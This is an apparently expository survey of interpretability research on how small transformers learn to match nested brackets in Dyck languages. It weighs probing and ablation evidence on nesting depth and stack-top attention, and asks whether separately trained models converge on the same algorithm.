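The perfect recovery is not evidence of what the model has learned, because restoring the whole vector after second-layer attention must reproduce the original prediction in any two-layer transformer. Only an MLP, normalisation and the conversion to probabilities remain after that point, and all of these work on each position separately. The paper acknowledges this in its appendix, calling it an architectural identity.

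Copying the closing position's vector after the first layer recovered no answers. It should have recovered at least some if the first layer had already brought the bracket type to that position. The first layer evidently doesn't do this, so the type arrives through second-layer attention, as the attention pattern suggested.

Patching between strings that differ only in bracket type does not show how the head finds the right position. A probe for nesting depth gave the same readings on both strings, while a probe for the type of bracket at the top of the stack switched completely to the replacement bracket.

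### Why removing nesting depth changes so little

In the count-then-match construction, the second-layer head finds the top of the stack by matching nesting depths. If the trained models do the same, they should encode nesting depth and depend on it. Sharma and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream after the last layer to look for depth and a second quantity they call distance. In the main text, they describe distance as how far back the matching opening bracket is, but in the appendix they fit the probe to the distance between two positions in the tree of nested brackets.

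On ordinary strings, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.67 with the true nesting depth, so depth can fairly be called decodable. For distance, the correlation was 0.35 and the errors were larger than always predicting the average would give, so "decodable" overstates that result. In the harder variants, the depth probe did better, explaining 71% to 89% of the variation.

The researchers then removed the directions that the probes had found:

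$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

Here h is the vector at a position, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1. Removing the depth directions from the residual stream cost the harder variants no accuracy at all. For distance, the result in the base model depended on how many directions they removed:

| Directions removed (of 64) | Accuracy change, distance probe | Accuracy change, random directions |
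|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing up to eight of the directions that the probe used for distance lowers accuracy much less than removing the same number of random directions. A likely reason is that random directions overlap with the information the final step uses, including the bracket type, while the distance directions mostly avoid it. Removing all 64 directions should delete the whole vector in both cases, and it did destroy nearly all accuracy.

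An experiment in the appendix suggests that the models use the nesting depth and distance they compute, although the results above, taken alone, suggest that they ignore them. Sharma and colleagues multiplied the probe's directions by the second-layer head's query and key matrices, removed the resulting components from its queries and keys, and recomputed the attention weights. Attention on the stack top fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Removing the components from the queries alone or the keys alone also caused large drops.

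The two results are compatible because the interventions act at different stages. At the end of `([{}`, the second-layer head has to choose between `(` and `[`, and nesting depth would be enough to tell them apart. Once the head has copied the type of `[`, the model can predict `]` from the type alone. The probes read the residual stream after the last layer, so removing their directions there happens after the head has finished its search, whereas removing them from the queries and keys happens during it. This fits the paper's conclusion that the probe's directions take part in second-layer attention. The same appendix reports that keeping only those directions in the queries and keys was also harmful, so the head relies on other information as well.

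Nesting depth may have another use that long-distance accuracy hardly measures. In Dyck-(20, 10), a model needs the depth to predict that no bracket can open at level 10, but long-distance accuracy scores only the brackets that close.

The paper compares residual-stream ablations with ablations of the same number of random directions, but it makes no such comparison for queries and keys. Removing half the dimensions of a query could plausibly disrupt attention whatever they encode. It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to nesting depth, because the sets of 8 to 32 directions presumably come from the distance probe. A regression that predicts one number yields only one direction.

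A small effect from ablating a direction is weak evidence that the model does not use the information a probe reads from it. Sharma and colleagues also ablated the direction from which a probe reads the type of the stack top, and this did much less damage than masking the connection. But after second-layer attention, the bracket type can reach the output only through the residual stream at the position where the model makes the prediction. The ablation must therefore have left a usable copy there. Jiang (2026) similarly found, in *Refit the Probe*, that a newly trained probe can still read nesting depth after such an ablation.

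### Agreement between subject and verb

Sharma and colleagues limit their conclusions to small models and bracket languages. As a first check outside brackets, they trained transformers of the same design on English sentences built from a template. Each sentence had one subject, up to three prepositional phrases containing other nouns, and a final token at which the model had to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the model must use the number of "key" and ignore "cabinets".

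Four training runs reached 99.2% to 99.4% accuracy, however many distracting nouns there were. In three of them, masking the second-layer connection from the verb position to the subject lowered accuracy by about 50 percentage points, to chance for a choice between singular and plural. In the fourth, part of the information travelled through the first layer, and accuracy fell sharply only when the researchers masked the connection in both layers. One bracket model also did its retrieval in the first layer, so separately trained models don't always use the same layer for this step.

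Here too, patching after second-layer attention fully restored the answer, as the architecture guarantees. The evidence that the model holds information it does not use is weaker than with brackets. The counterpart to nesting depth was the number of distracting nouns, which does not affect the correct answer, so there was little reason to expect the model to depend on it.

The sentences show a single attention connection carrying a grammatical feature past intervening words, but they don't require a stack. Each has one subject and one verb, so the model never has to finish an inner dependency before returning to an outer one. It would have to do so in a sentence like "the keys that the man holds are old", matching "man" with "holds" and then returning to "keys" for "are".

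### Does the mechanism count as recursion?

The models use the same operation at every nesting level. The second layer has only one head, so that head retrieves the open bracket whether it is the first or the tenth. On strings that reached a nesting depth of 8 or more, the head's attention to the stack top was almost perfect and long-distance accuracy was at least 99.4%.

The head also returns to unfinished brackets in the right order. In `([{}])`, it reads from `[` at the `}` and from `(` at the `]`. Like the count-then-match network, the trained model keeps no stack. It searches the whole prefix again at each position, and the search at `]` does not use the result of the search at `}`.

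This is enough for brackets because the model needs only the type of each unclosed bracket, which is already in the input. Resuming an unfinished calculation would take more, because the model would have to store a partial result that isn't in the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their attention maps. They wrote that recognising Dyck languages is "not tied to recursion" and depends on learning representations that let the model look up the right earlier bracket.

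Sharma and colleagues at first seem to have strong evidence of extrapolation. They report long-distance accuracy of at least 99.4% on two "out-of-distribution" splits, one for length and one for nesting depth. In the length split, training strings had at most 64 symbols and test strings at least 128. In the depth split, training strings nested to at most 4 levels and test strings to at least 8.

The appendix indicates that only the probes were retrained for these splits. The length split has 759 training strings and the depth split has 567, which fits the 1,000-string set used for the probes. The transformers were trained on 10,000 strings with lengths up to 512 and nesting depths up to 10, so the long and deep test strings were new to the probes but within the transformers' training range. Depth and distance probes transfer poorly to these strings, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.38,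 but this result doesn't test how the transformers handle nesting deeper than 10.

Longer strings would probably cause errors too, because these models use a learned vector for each position and training never adjusted the vectors beyond position 512. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* gives this explanation for why its own models with learned position vectors failed on strings longer than those in training.

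Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested deeper nesting in a closely related experiment, reported in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer, one-head models on Dyck-(20, 10) and tested them on strings from Dyck-(20, 20). Accuracy on long-distance pairs was about 75%, far above the 5% expected from guessing but well below the near-perfect scores on new bracket patterns within the trained depth. Accuracy on the deeper strings rose slightly when the researchers forced the second-layer head to read only from its highest-scoring position, so some errors came from attention spreading over several brackets even though the right one had the highest score.

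Accuracy fell similarly in Ebrahimi and colleagues' models with a start symbol, from about 94% at nesting depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. Their training strings had at most 50 brackets, so they could nest 25 levels deep, but strings that deep would have been rare. The construction in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* may explain why stack-top attention becomes less regular in deeper strings. Its matching step must convert each nesting depth into a distinct angle, and the paper argues that a trained network has difficulty learning this conversion and extending it to unlimited depth.

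## Do models use the nesting depth that probes can read from them?

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, looked for nesting depth in models trained on languages that require only counting. The languages were Dyck-1, which has a single bracket type, and Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4 and Shuffle-6. A Shuffle-k string interleaves k Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type. Each type must balance, but brackets of different types may cross, so `([)]` is in Shuffle-2 but not in Dyck-2.

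At each position, the single-layer models had to predict all the symbols that could legally come next. An opening bracket is always legal in Shuffle-k, and a closing bracket is legal whenever at least one bracket of its type is open. After `([)`, the nesting depth is 0 for round brackets and 1 for square brackets, so the legal symbols are `(`, `[` and `]`. Tiwari and colleagues describe this as keeping one stack per bracket type. The items in each stack are identical, so a counter could replace it.

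Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, showed that one layer is enough for this. Their construction counts brackets by averaging, like the first layer of the count-then-match network, but separately for each type. It doesn't have to undo the division by position, because the task depends only on whether each type's nesting depth is above zero. The internal vectors of their trained models correlated strongly with the construction, but the learned counts didn't always work on longer strings. After training on Shuffle-2 strings of up to 50 symbols, a model with standard position encodings scored 63.3% on strings of 101 to 150 symbols, compared with 93.0% for a model with no position encoding.

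### How well the probes work

Tiwari and colleagues trained a separate probe for each bracket type to classify its nesting depth from the vector after the layer. A flexible probe can score well by memorising its training data, so they also trained control probes on the same vectors with randomised labels. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, lists these values for their linear probes, each for one bracket type:

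| Language | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 48.8% |
| Shuffle-2 | 68.7% |
| Shuffle-4 | 83.6% |
| Shuffle-6 | 85.8% |

Tiwari and colleagues suggest that probes do better with more types because each type's nesting depth then changes less often. The control may exaggerate the result. A selectivity of 85.8% means that the control probe scored at most 14.2%. But with six types sharing at most 50 brackets, each type averages at most about eight and rarely nests beyond 4 levels. Always guessing the most common nesting depth should therefore be right at least a fifth of the time, so the probe's advantage over a constant guess is probably smaller than its selectivity.

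Jiang used a stricter control on Dyck-2 models, shuffling whole sequences of depth labels between strings so that a control probe could still learn which nesting depths are common at each position. The control probes scored about 24% and the real ones 100%, so there is little doubt that a linear probe can read nesting depth from models like these.

Tiwari and colleagues also tested their probes on a transformer that they had compiled from a known Dyck-1 program instead of training it. The probes recovered the nesting depth there too, which confirms that they can detect a counter. This doesn't show that a trained model uses one, and Tiwari and colleagues say they make no causal claim.

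### Removing one direction just before the output

Singh looked for the causal evidence in one-layer models of the same design. A linear depth probe has one row of weights for each possible nesting depth. From these rows, Singh computed the single direction that accounts for most of the variation in the probe's scores, and removed it from the model's vectors. The share of strings the model got entirely right fell to nearly 0%, while removing a random direction had no effect. The paper includes Dyck-1 among its languages but reports ablations only for Shuffle-2, Shuffle-4, Shuffle-6 and Shuffle-8.

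Accuracy at individual positions fell less than accuracy on whole strings, because one mistake makes the whole string wrong. If a model were right 90% of the time at each position and its errors were independent, it would get only about 7% of 25-symbol strings entirely right.

A more serious limitation is that Singh edited only the final hidden states, after the attention and MLP computations were done, and passed them straight to the output layer. The experiment can therefore only show which directions the output layer uses.

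In Shuffle-k, the output layer needs information about whether each type has any open brackets. A probe that separates a nesting depth of 0 from all others will tend to find nearly the same direction as the output weights for that type's closing bracket, so removing that direction also removes the information the output layer needs. A model that stored only whether each type has any open brackets could collapse in the same way. Singh's result is therefore good evidence that the output depends on something correlated with nesting depth, but it doesn't show that the model uses the difference between depths of, say, 3 and 4.

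### Counting brackets or identifying the stack top

Sharma and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with Dyck-(20, 10) and its harder variants, where removing the depth direction from the last layer's residual stream had almost no effect. This may be because a model can close brackets of one type just by counting, but with many types it has to track which bracket is on top of the stack.

The explanation needs one correction, because Shuffle-6 has six bracket types and Singh's ablation was still destructive there. The number of types matters less than whether they have to close in order. The legal next symbols depend on the following information, assuming in each case that the model also has to predict where the string can end:

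| Language | Opening bracket | Closing bracket | End of string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | always legal | nesting depth above 0 | nesting depth 0 |
| Shuffle-k | always legal | its own type's nesting depth above 0 | every type at 0 |
| Dyck-(k, D) | nesting depth below D | must match the stack top | nesting depth 0 |

Sharma and colleagues scored only long-distance closing brackets, which a model can predict without the nesting depth once attention has copied the type of the bracket on top of the stack. Singh scored every legal symbol at every position. The two studies also used different languages, and either difference could explain the conflicting results.

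Scoring a Dyck-(k, D) model on the full set of legal next symbols at each position, as Altabaa and colleagues do, would help test the explanation. If it is right, a model whose final vectors have had nesting depth removed should still choose the correct closing bracket but make errors about when a bracket may open and when the string may end. Sharma and colleagues don't report those errors, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

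### A code model that uses bracket counts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace. In one task, nesting depth determined the answer, because the model had to close a flat list with `]` and a nested list with `]]`.

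Gao and colleagues found a three-step mechanism. First, the embedding of `[` activates a few channels that mark opening brackets. An attention head in layer 2 then averages this signal over the context and writes the result to the residual stream. Finally, a head in layer 4 applies a threshold to this average, and the model predicts `]]` if the average exceeds it.

To find such circuits, they froze parts of the network at their average values and kept the smallest set of components that could still do the task. Deleting those components from the full model badly damaged its performance. This method tests components throughout the network, unlike Singh's edit.

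The mechanism also predicts specific mistakes. Gao and colleagues describe the head as averaging over all the tokens so far, so its output falls as the list gets longer. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, lower than the 0.1 from one opening bracket among 10 tokens. As predicted, the model incorrectly closed long nested lists with a single `]`, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`.

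The researchers predicted errors from the mechanism and then found them, which is stronger evidence that the model uses this quantity than a probe could provide. But the quantity is closer to the density of opening brackets than to nesting depth. It works for lists of typical length and fails when density is a poor guide to depth.

### Why one ablation settles so little

Jiang objects to the method that produced both the large drop and the near-zero one. Removing a probe's direction shows whether a model needs depth information only if that information is gone afterwards, which is easy to check by training a new probe on the altered vectors.

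In Jiang's experiments, the new probe was almost as accurate after the ablation as before it. Probes on the first layer's output in a small transformer trained on Dyck-2 scored 100% both times. Across 60 trained models of several designs, on bracket and non-bracket tasks, removing one direction changed a new probe's accuracy by more than 0.02 in only two cases. The ablation still reduced the models' accuracy on the Dyck task by close to a third.

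Jiang explains this with a vector of two coordinates. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no quantity y twice:

$$h = (y,\ y)$$

If a model stores nesting depth y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first, removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The old probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. If the model's later layers read the first copy, performance collapses even though y is still available, whereas if they read the second, performance stays the same even if the model depends entirely on y.

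The example assumes that the probe gives more weight to one copy. A regularised probe would weight two identical copies equally, so ablating the probe's direction would erase both. But if one copy is noisier, the probe gives more weight to the cleaner one, and the ablation leaves part of y behind.

The same problem undermines Singh's suggestion that the sharp collapse points to a lack of alternative encodings. The output layer has fixed weights, so it can't switch to a second copy when the first disappears.

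Removing a probe's direction may barely lower accuracy even when a model uses nesting depth. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models to output the nesting depth of Dyck-2 strings. One was Pythia-160M, a transformer language model, and the other was Mamba-130M, which carries a running state instead of using attention. After the last layer, only normalisation and the output step remain, so the vector there must contain the answer. When Jiang removed the probe's direction at that point, Pythia lost 18.6% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba lost only 0.7%. Sharma and colleagues also removed a single direction after the last layer, so their near-zero result for nesting depth can't establish that their models ignore it.

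### Erasing the information more thoroughly

Iterative nullspace projection addresses the problem of leftover copies by repeating the ablation:

1. Train a linear probe on the vectors at one layer.
2. Remove the probe's direction from all of those vectors.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and remove its direction too.
4. Continue until no linear probe does better than chance, or until a limit on the number of directions is reached.
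5. Run the model with all the collected directions removed at that layer, and measure its performance.

In the two-coordinate example, the first round leaves (0, y) and the second leaves (0, 0). A real model may need dozens of rounds, and removing that many directions can reduce accuracy regardless of what they encode. Jiang therefore removed the same number of random directions for comparison, and measured each drop in accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy above chance.

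In the small Dyck-2 transformer, whose vectors have 128 dimensions, removing 32 directions after the first layer reduced performance by 0.83, clearly more than the 0.04 drop from removing 32 random directions. Removing 100 directions reduced performance by 0.93, but removing 100 random ones reduced it by 0.59, so this comparison is much less informative. Even with 100 directions removed, a new probe could read the nesting depth correctly 31% of the time, although guessing the most common depth at each position would achieve most of that accuracy.

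Jiang removed up to 256 of 768 directions in the pretrained models. The table's second task is Parity, in which the model reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

| Task | Model | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Cost of removing probe directions | Cost of removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 53.8% | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 63.5% | 0.89 | 0.01 |
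| Dyck-2 nesting depth | Pythia-160M | 42.0% | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Dyck-2 nesting depth | Mamba-130M | 49.2% | 0.71 | 0.10 |

The effects of 0.71 and 0.89 that Jiang highlights in the introduction are for Parity. The evidence about brackets is weaker, especially for Pythia, where erasing random directions alone had an effect of 0.42. The erasure was also incomplete when judged against chance, which is 50% for Parity and about 9% for nesting depth. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

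Removing the information that a linear probe reads does not always harm a model's performance much. In one run of a small Mamba model on Parity, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe to chance accuracy but did not affect the model's performance at all. The model evidently didn't depend on the linearly readable copy at that layer, though it may have held the information in a nonlinear form.

The method can also remove too much. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) used it to erase three kinds of grammatical information from the language model BERT. For two of the three, random projections lowered word-prediction accuracy more than the same number of targeted ones. Erasing grammatical relations between words took 779 projections and lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%, while 779 random projections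 lowered it to 4.7%.

Two alternatives, mean projection and LEACE, did much better. Mean projection removes the differences between the average vectors of the classes. In Jiang's example, the average vector is (1, 1) when y is 1 and (0, 0) when y is 0, so removing the diagonal between them erases both copies at once. For the same grammatical relations, mean projection lowered accuracy to 79.5% with only 41 projections, while 41 random projections left it at 94.0%. LEACE, a related method that is guaranteed to remove all linear information about the target, gave similar results. Jiang's random controls account for the number of directions removed, but not for other useful information that those directions may carry along with nesting depth. Repeating the bracket experiments with mean projection or LEACE would show how much of the drop in performance comes from losing depth.

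### Nesting depth without the contents of a stack

Jiang trained models to output the nesting depth itself, whereas Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict the next bracket. In Jiang's task, the prefixes `([` and `[(` have the same label, although they need different closing brackets. Jiang's models depend on nesting depth, which is unsurprising given their task, but this doesn't show that a model trained to predict brackets does too.

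The paper's Appendix G shows how much the training task matters. Jiang trained two groups of models on the same Dyck-2 strings, one to predict the type of the stack top and the other to predict the nesting depth. The test used positions where a closing bracket had just exposed an older opening bracket at least eight symbols back. Total bracket counts can help predict the type of that older bracket, so Jiang matched the test strings on those counts and on their last four symbols. Probes that used only the counts and those four symbols then scored exactly 50%.

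In four-layer transformers trained to predict the type of bracket on top of the stack, a probe after the third layer read that type with 96.1% accuracy. In transformers trained to predict nesting depth, the accuracy was 54.3%, so these models had learned how many brackets were open with almost no readable trace of which one was on top. Finding nesting depth in a model is therefore not evidence of a stack, although both papers on Shuffle-k use the phrase "stack representations" in their titles. The difference between the two training tasks disappeared when Jiang compared models with 1.4 billion parameters at similar task accuracy. Probes read the top of the stack with 84% to 87% accuracy whichever task those models had learned.

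Jiang removed one probe direction for whatever each model had been trained to predict. In transformers, this reduced performance by an average of 0.72 and 0.95 on two tasks about stack contents, and by 0.78 and 0.71 on two tasks about nesting depth. Models trained on either kind of task had a fragile direction, with no consistent difference between the two kinds. These results don't support the idea that counts sit in a single fragile direction while bracket types are spread more widely, which would have helped to explain why Singh's results differed from those of Sharma and colleagues.

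Jiang also labelled Python functions with running bracket counts and fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to output them. Probe accuracy came within one percentage point of its peak about halfway through Pythia's layers and about five-sixths of the way through Mamba's. But a probe on Pythia's input layer already predicted 85.9% of the labels correctly, because most code is only shallowly nested. The counts also include brackets inside strings and comments, which don't affect the code's nesting. Jiang reports only probe results for this task, and these are not evidence that the models use the counts.

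The most relevant evidence on ordinary language models is Jiang's probing of Pythia-1.4B without fine-tuning. Probe accuracy peaked at 73% in layer 3 of 24 for nesting depth, and at 86% in layer 7 for the type of the item on top of the stack. Counting and then matching would produce this order, but so would other mechanisms, and Jiang did not intervene on the model to tell them apart.

### What remains open about depth

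Probes can read nesting depth from every kind of bracket model discussed here, and models use it, or something close to it, when the task requires a count. The evidence does not establish that models predicting brackets of several types use nesting depth to find the top of the stack. The best evidence for this is Sharma and colleagues' ablation of the second-layer head's queries and keys, but it lacked a comparison with random directions.

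A better test would remove nesting depth from the first layer's output before the second-layer head computes its queries and keys. Training a new probe could check that the information was gone, and removing random directions instead could show how much damage to expect from the edit alone. If the head finds the stack top by matching depths, its attention should shift to opening brackets at other depths, and the model should close brackets with the wrong type. If the head still finds the right bracket, it must be using something other than depth.

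## Do separately trained models learn the same bracket algorithm?

Even a conclusive test of how one model finds the stack top would apply only to that model. Training starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data and design can learn different algorithms. Ebrahimi et al., Sharma et al. and Friedman et al. all trained two-layer models in which a second-layer head attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. Wen et al. also trained two-layer models, with one head per layer, on Dyck-(2, 4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All of their models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most didn't attend to the stack top, and the attention patterns differed between runs.

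### Ignoring closed pairs or cancelling them

The next closing bracket must be `)` both after `([]` and after `(` followed by a thousand `[]` pairs, so an accurate model must keep closed pairs from affecting its prediction. An attention head can do this by attending only to the stack top. Wen and colleagues analyse another method, in which the head attends to closed pairs but the contributions of each pair's two brackets cancel.

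Suppose the head at the end of `([]` puts 30% of its attention on `[` and 10% on `]`. If `[` has the value vector v and `]` has −3v, the pair adds 0.3v − 0.3v = 0 to the output. Only the contributions of `(` and the start symbol are left. At a later position, the head might give the two brackets 6% and 2%, and they would still cancel. If it gave them 5% each, they would leave 0.05v − 0.15v = −0.1v. So the amounts of attention can vary freely, as long as their ratio is the same at every position that looks back at the pair. Attention weights are proportional to exponentials of scores, so a fixed ratio means a fixed difference between scores:

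$$s(q, \text{open}_{i,d}) - s(q, \text{close}_{i,d-1}) = a_{i,d} \quad \text{for every } q$$

Here, s is the second-layer attention score, i is the type of the pair, d is the nesting depth just after the pair opens, and q is the closing bracket at which the model makes its prediction. The constant a can depend on i and d but not on q.

Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition and compare it to the pumping lemma, a theorem about parts of a string that can be repeated any number of times without taking the string out of the language. Their proof repeats a closed pair of brackets. Suppose an outer `(` adds (1, 0) to the head's output, an outer `{` adds (−1, 0), and each closed pair inside adds (0, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs, the totals for the two strings are (1, 100) and (−1, 100). Layer normalisation rescales both to length 1, so they differ by only 0.02, although one string must be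 closed with `)` and the other with `}`. The difference shrinks towards zero as more pairs are added. In a model that is right at every length, closed pairs must therefore add nothing to the output.

Very different attention patterns meet this condition. Uniform attention meets it because every score difference is zero. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer model with uniform attention and no position encoding can generate bounded Dyck strings of any length. The model needs a start symbol, because without one `(` and `((` would give the same average. When they fixed the attention as uniform and trained everything else, the models exceeded 99% accuracy.

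In the paper's construction, each combination of bracket type and nesting depth has its own direction. After `([{}`, the curly pair has cancelled, and the head's output has one component for a round bracket at depth 1 and another for a square bracket at depth 2. The MLP then looks up the entry at the current depth, 2, and predicts `]`. The head's output lists every open bracket, so a model can hold a complete stack in its residual stream even if its attention shows no sign of one.

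The proof that balance is necessary applies only to models whose first layer passes on just the type and nesting depth of each bracket. This excludes the position term that the count-then-match network relies on. Wen and colleagues argue that relaxing this restriction can only add solutions. That supports their point about variety, but the added solutions need not satisfy the balance condition.

For nearly optimal models, a second theorem bounds what remains of each pair's contribution, relative to the contribution of the brackets that matter, by a constant divided by the string length. But with the bracket probabilities used in the experiments, a model counts as nearly optimal only if its loss is below about 10⁻⁴⁰ on strings of 33 symbols, the shortest length the theorem covers for a nesting limit of 4. No trained model comes close to that, so only experiments can show whether trained models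 balance their brackets.

### How far apart the runs are

Wen and colleagues compared two runs by squaring the difference between the runs' attention weights at every pair of positions and summing the squares. Across 40 random initialisations, the second-layer patterns on one test string differed by 2.20 on average in models with a position encoding and by 2.27 in models without one. Randomly generated patterns differed by 2.85.

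A slightly different architecture gave larger differences on strings of 19 symbols, where random patterns differed by 3.3:

| Language | Layers in the model | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(2, 4) | 2 | 0.05 | 7.7 | – |
| Dyck-(2, 4) | 3 | 0.07 | 5.1 | 24.1 |
| Dyck-(3, 8) | 2 | 0.18 | 7.0 | – |
| Dyck-(3, 8) | 3 | 0.15 | 6.3 | 25.5 |

Trained models differ more than random patterns do because random patterns spread their weight over many positions, which keeps them fairly close together. Two heads that each focus on a single but different position differ by 2 at every step. The high values in later layers mean that each run learned a focused pattern, but on different positions. The first layers nearly agree, with close to uniform attention in every run, which is consistent with counting.

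The paper's abstract claims that training reaches "vastly different solutions" even under severe constraints on the architecture, but the evidence is mixed. In the most constrained setting, Wen and colleagues replaced the first layer with a fixed code for bracket type and nesting depth. Changing the code or the learning rate still produced visibly different attention. When only the random seed changed, the average difference in attention between runs fell to 0.24, so the runs mostly agreed.

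Different attention patterns also don't necessarily mean different algorithms. If two models have unrelated patterns that satisfy the balance condition, both could be cancelling closed pairs and looking up what remains. Their attention maps would then make the models look more different than they are.

Wen and colleagues tested whether balance matters in practice by measuring accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. Among models with a fixed first layer, those that violated the balance condition more tended to do worse on these strings. They then added a term to the training loss that penalised a model if putting a block of closed brackets before the string changed its predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy at the longer lengths. On test strings that stopped before all the brackets had closed, the correlation between violations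 and accuracy disappeared, but the extra training term still helped. Standard training had apparently produced models that cancelled closed pairs only approximately, which is accurate enough for strings of 28 symbols but not for strings of 400.

### What a single head or weight matrix can reveal

Wen and colleagues call methods "myopic" if they examine one component at a time. Their balance condition connects a head's scores to its value vectors, so the attention pattern alone is not enough to tell whether a pair cancels.

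A tidy attention pattern can also be misleading. A one-layer model trained to copy Dyck strings reached over 90% accuracy while its head attended only to closing brackets. This pattern doesn't show that the head tracks which brackets have closed, because copying needs no information from other positions and the residual stream already carries each symbol to the output.

The paper also proves a more abstract result about weight matrices. If a large transformer has random weights and four times as many layers as a target network, then with high probability, setting some of its weights to zero can make it closely approximate the target. Half of the layers are enough for this, and the others can pass their input along unchanged. So for any chosen weight matrix, there are two pruned networks that behave differently but have identical weights in that matrix. The shared matrix can be in a layer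 that does nothing in either network, which makes the result less worrying. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them.

### Simplified models that agree only on familiar strings

Friedman and colleagues' models, trained on Dyck-(20, 10), resemble the count-then-match network more closely. In the second-layer head, the direction of a key or query vector varies with nesting depth, and its length grows with position. The models differ slightly from that network in the first layer, which gives extra weight to the start symbol and has value vectors that encode bracket type and position, information that counting doesn't require.

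Researchers often get descriptions like this by reducing a model's vectors to a few dimensions and studying the result. Friedman and colleagues tested whether a model with simplified vectors behaves like the original. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them by either keeping only the directions with the most variation or replacing each vector with the average of its cluster. Then they ran the model with the simplified vectors.

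On strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing but new bracket types, a version that kept 4 of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On patterns absent from training, the original was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often made different predictions. This gap also appeared on new patterns of at most 32 symbols, so length alone does not explain it. At nesting depths 11 and 12, just beyond the training limit, a version with eight dimensions failed in some cases where the original succeeded. Clustering produced the same kind of gap.

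The errors suggest that the reduced vectors in the simplified models still separate odd nesting depths from even ones and keep rough information about depth, but lose some of the finer differences. There is always an even number of symbols between an opening bracket and its partner, so a head can rule out half of the positions just by telling odd depths from even ones. Without the finer differences, the head tends to choose a position that is wrong by an even number of steps. Short, familiar strings may have so few candidates that the rough depth information is enough.

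Like the original model and its simplified version, two training runs that both score well can't be told apart by their answers on familiar strings, and a description that fits one may wrongly predict the other's answers on deeper strings. Even when the head was forced to read from a single position, the simplified model stayed faithful to the original on every test set except the one with deeper nesting.

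### The same test on Java

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on 202,395 Java functions with nesting depth up to 3, then tested them on 2,817 Java functions with deeper nesting and on JavaScript, PHP and Go functions with the same depths as in training. The models had four layers with four heads each, and the researchers simplified one head at a time.

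Simplifying a head changed predictions more often in the unfamiliar languages than in Java, averaged over all characters that the original model predicted correctly. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in human-written code, the surrounding text often reveals which bracket comes next, so a small error in one head matters less than it would in a Dyck string.

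Most characters in a program aren't brackets, so an average over all characters could hide a problem with nesting. When the researchers looked only at closing brackets, the simplified models matched the original less well on deeper functions. The gap grew somewhat when they removed clues from context by reassigning the brackets at random and using more bracket types.

The largest numerical gap reported is for words that had already appeared in the function. Reducing one last-layer head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on unfamiliar languages. This head appears to work as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. Like bracket matching, this requires attending to one particular earlier position.

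### One bracket head in molecule models

In *SMolLM*, Jindal and Ju (2026) trained looped transformers to generate molecules written as text, such as `CC(=O)O` for acetic acid, where the round brackets enclose a branch. Each model applied one block of layers eight times per symbol. The researchers compared models with 53,000 and 206,000 parameters, training each size from three random seeds. To find the parts responsible for brackets, they switched off one of the four attention heads during one of the eight passes and had the model generate 2,000 molecules.

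In the larger model, switching off one particular head in the first pass raised the share of molecules with bracket errors by 23 percentage points. The effect was 17 points in the second pass, 5 in the third and less than 2 after that. No other head had an effect of 2 points or more, and chemistry errors stayed at their usual rate. The critical head was number 1, 2 or 0 depending on the seed, but heads in a layer run in parallel and their numbering is arbitrary, so this is not a difference in algorithm.

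Jindal and Ju conclude that the smaller model distributes bracket matching across heads. This is true of one seed, where no head raised bracket errors by more than 3 points in the first pass. But the largest increase from any single head averaged 10 points over the three seeds, so it must have averaged about 13 or 14 in the other two. Those two seem to have had a bracket head, as the larger model did, but a less critical one. The results may vary as much between runs as between model sizes, and three runs are too few to tell.

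It is also uncertain what the head computes. Branches use one type of bracket, so a counter would be enough to balance them.

### Do causal tests avoid the problem?

Jindal and Ju switched heads off because Wen and colleagues had shown that attention patterns can mislead. This is a reasonable reply to much of the criticism, and Wen and colleagues write that their results do not contradict efforts to work out the circuits of a particular model.

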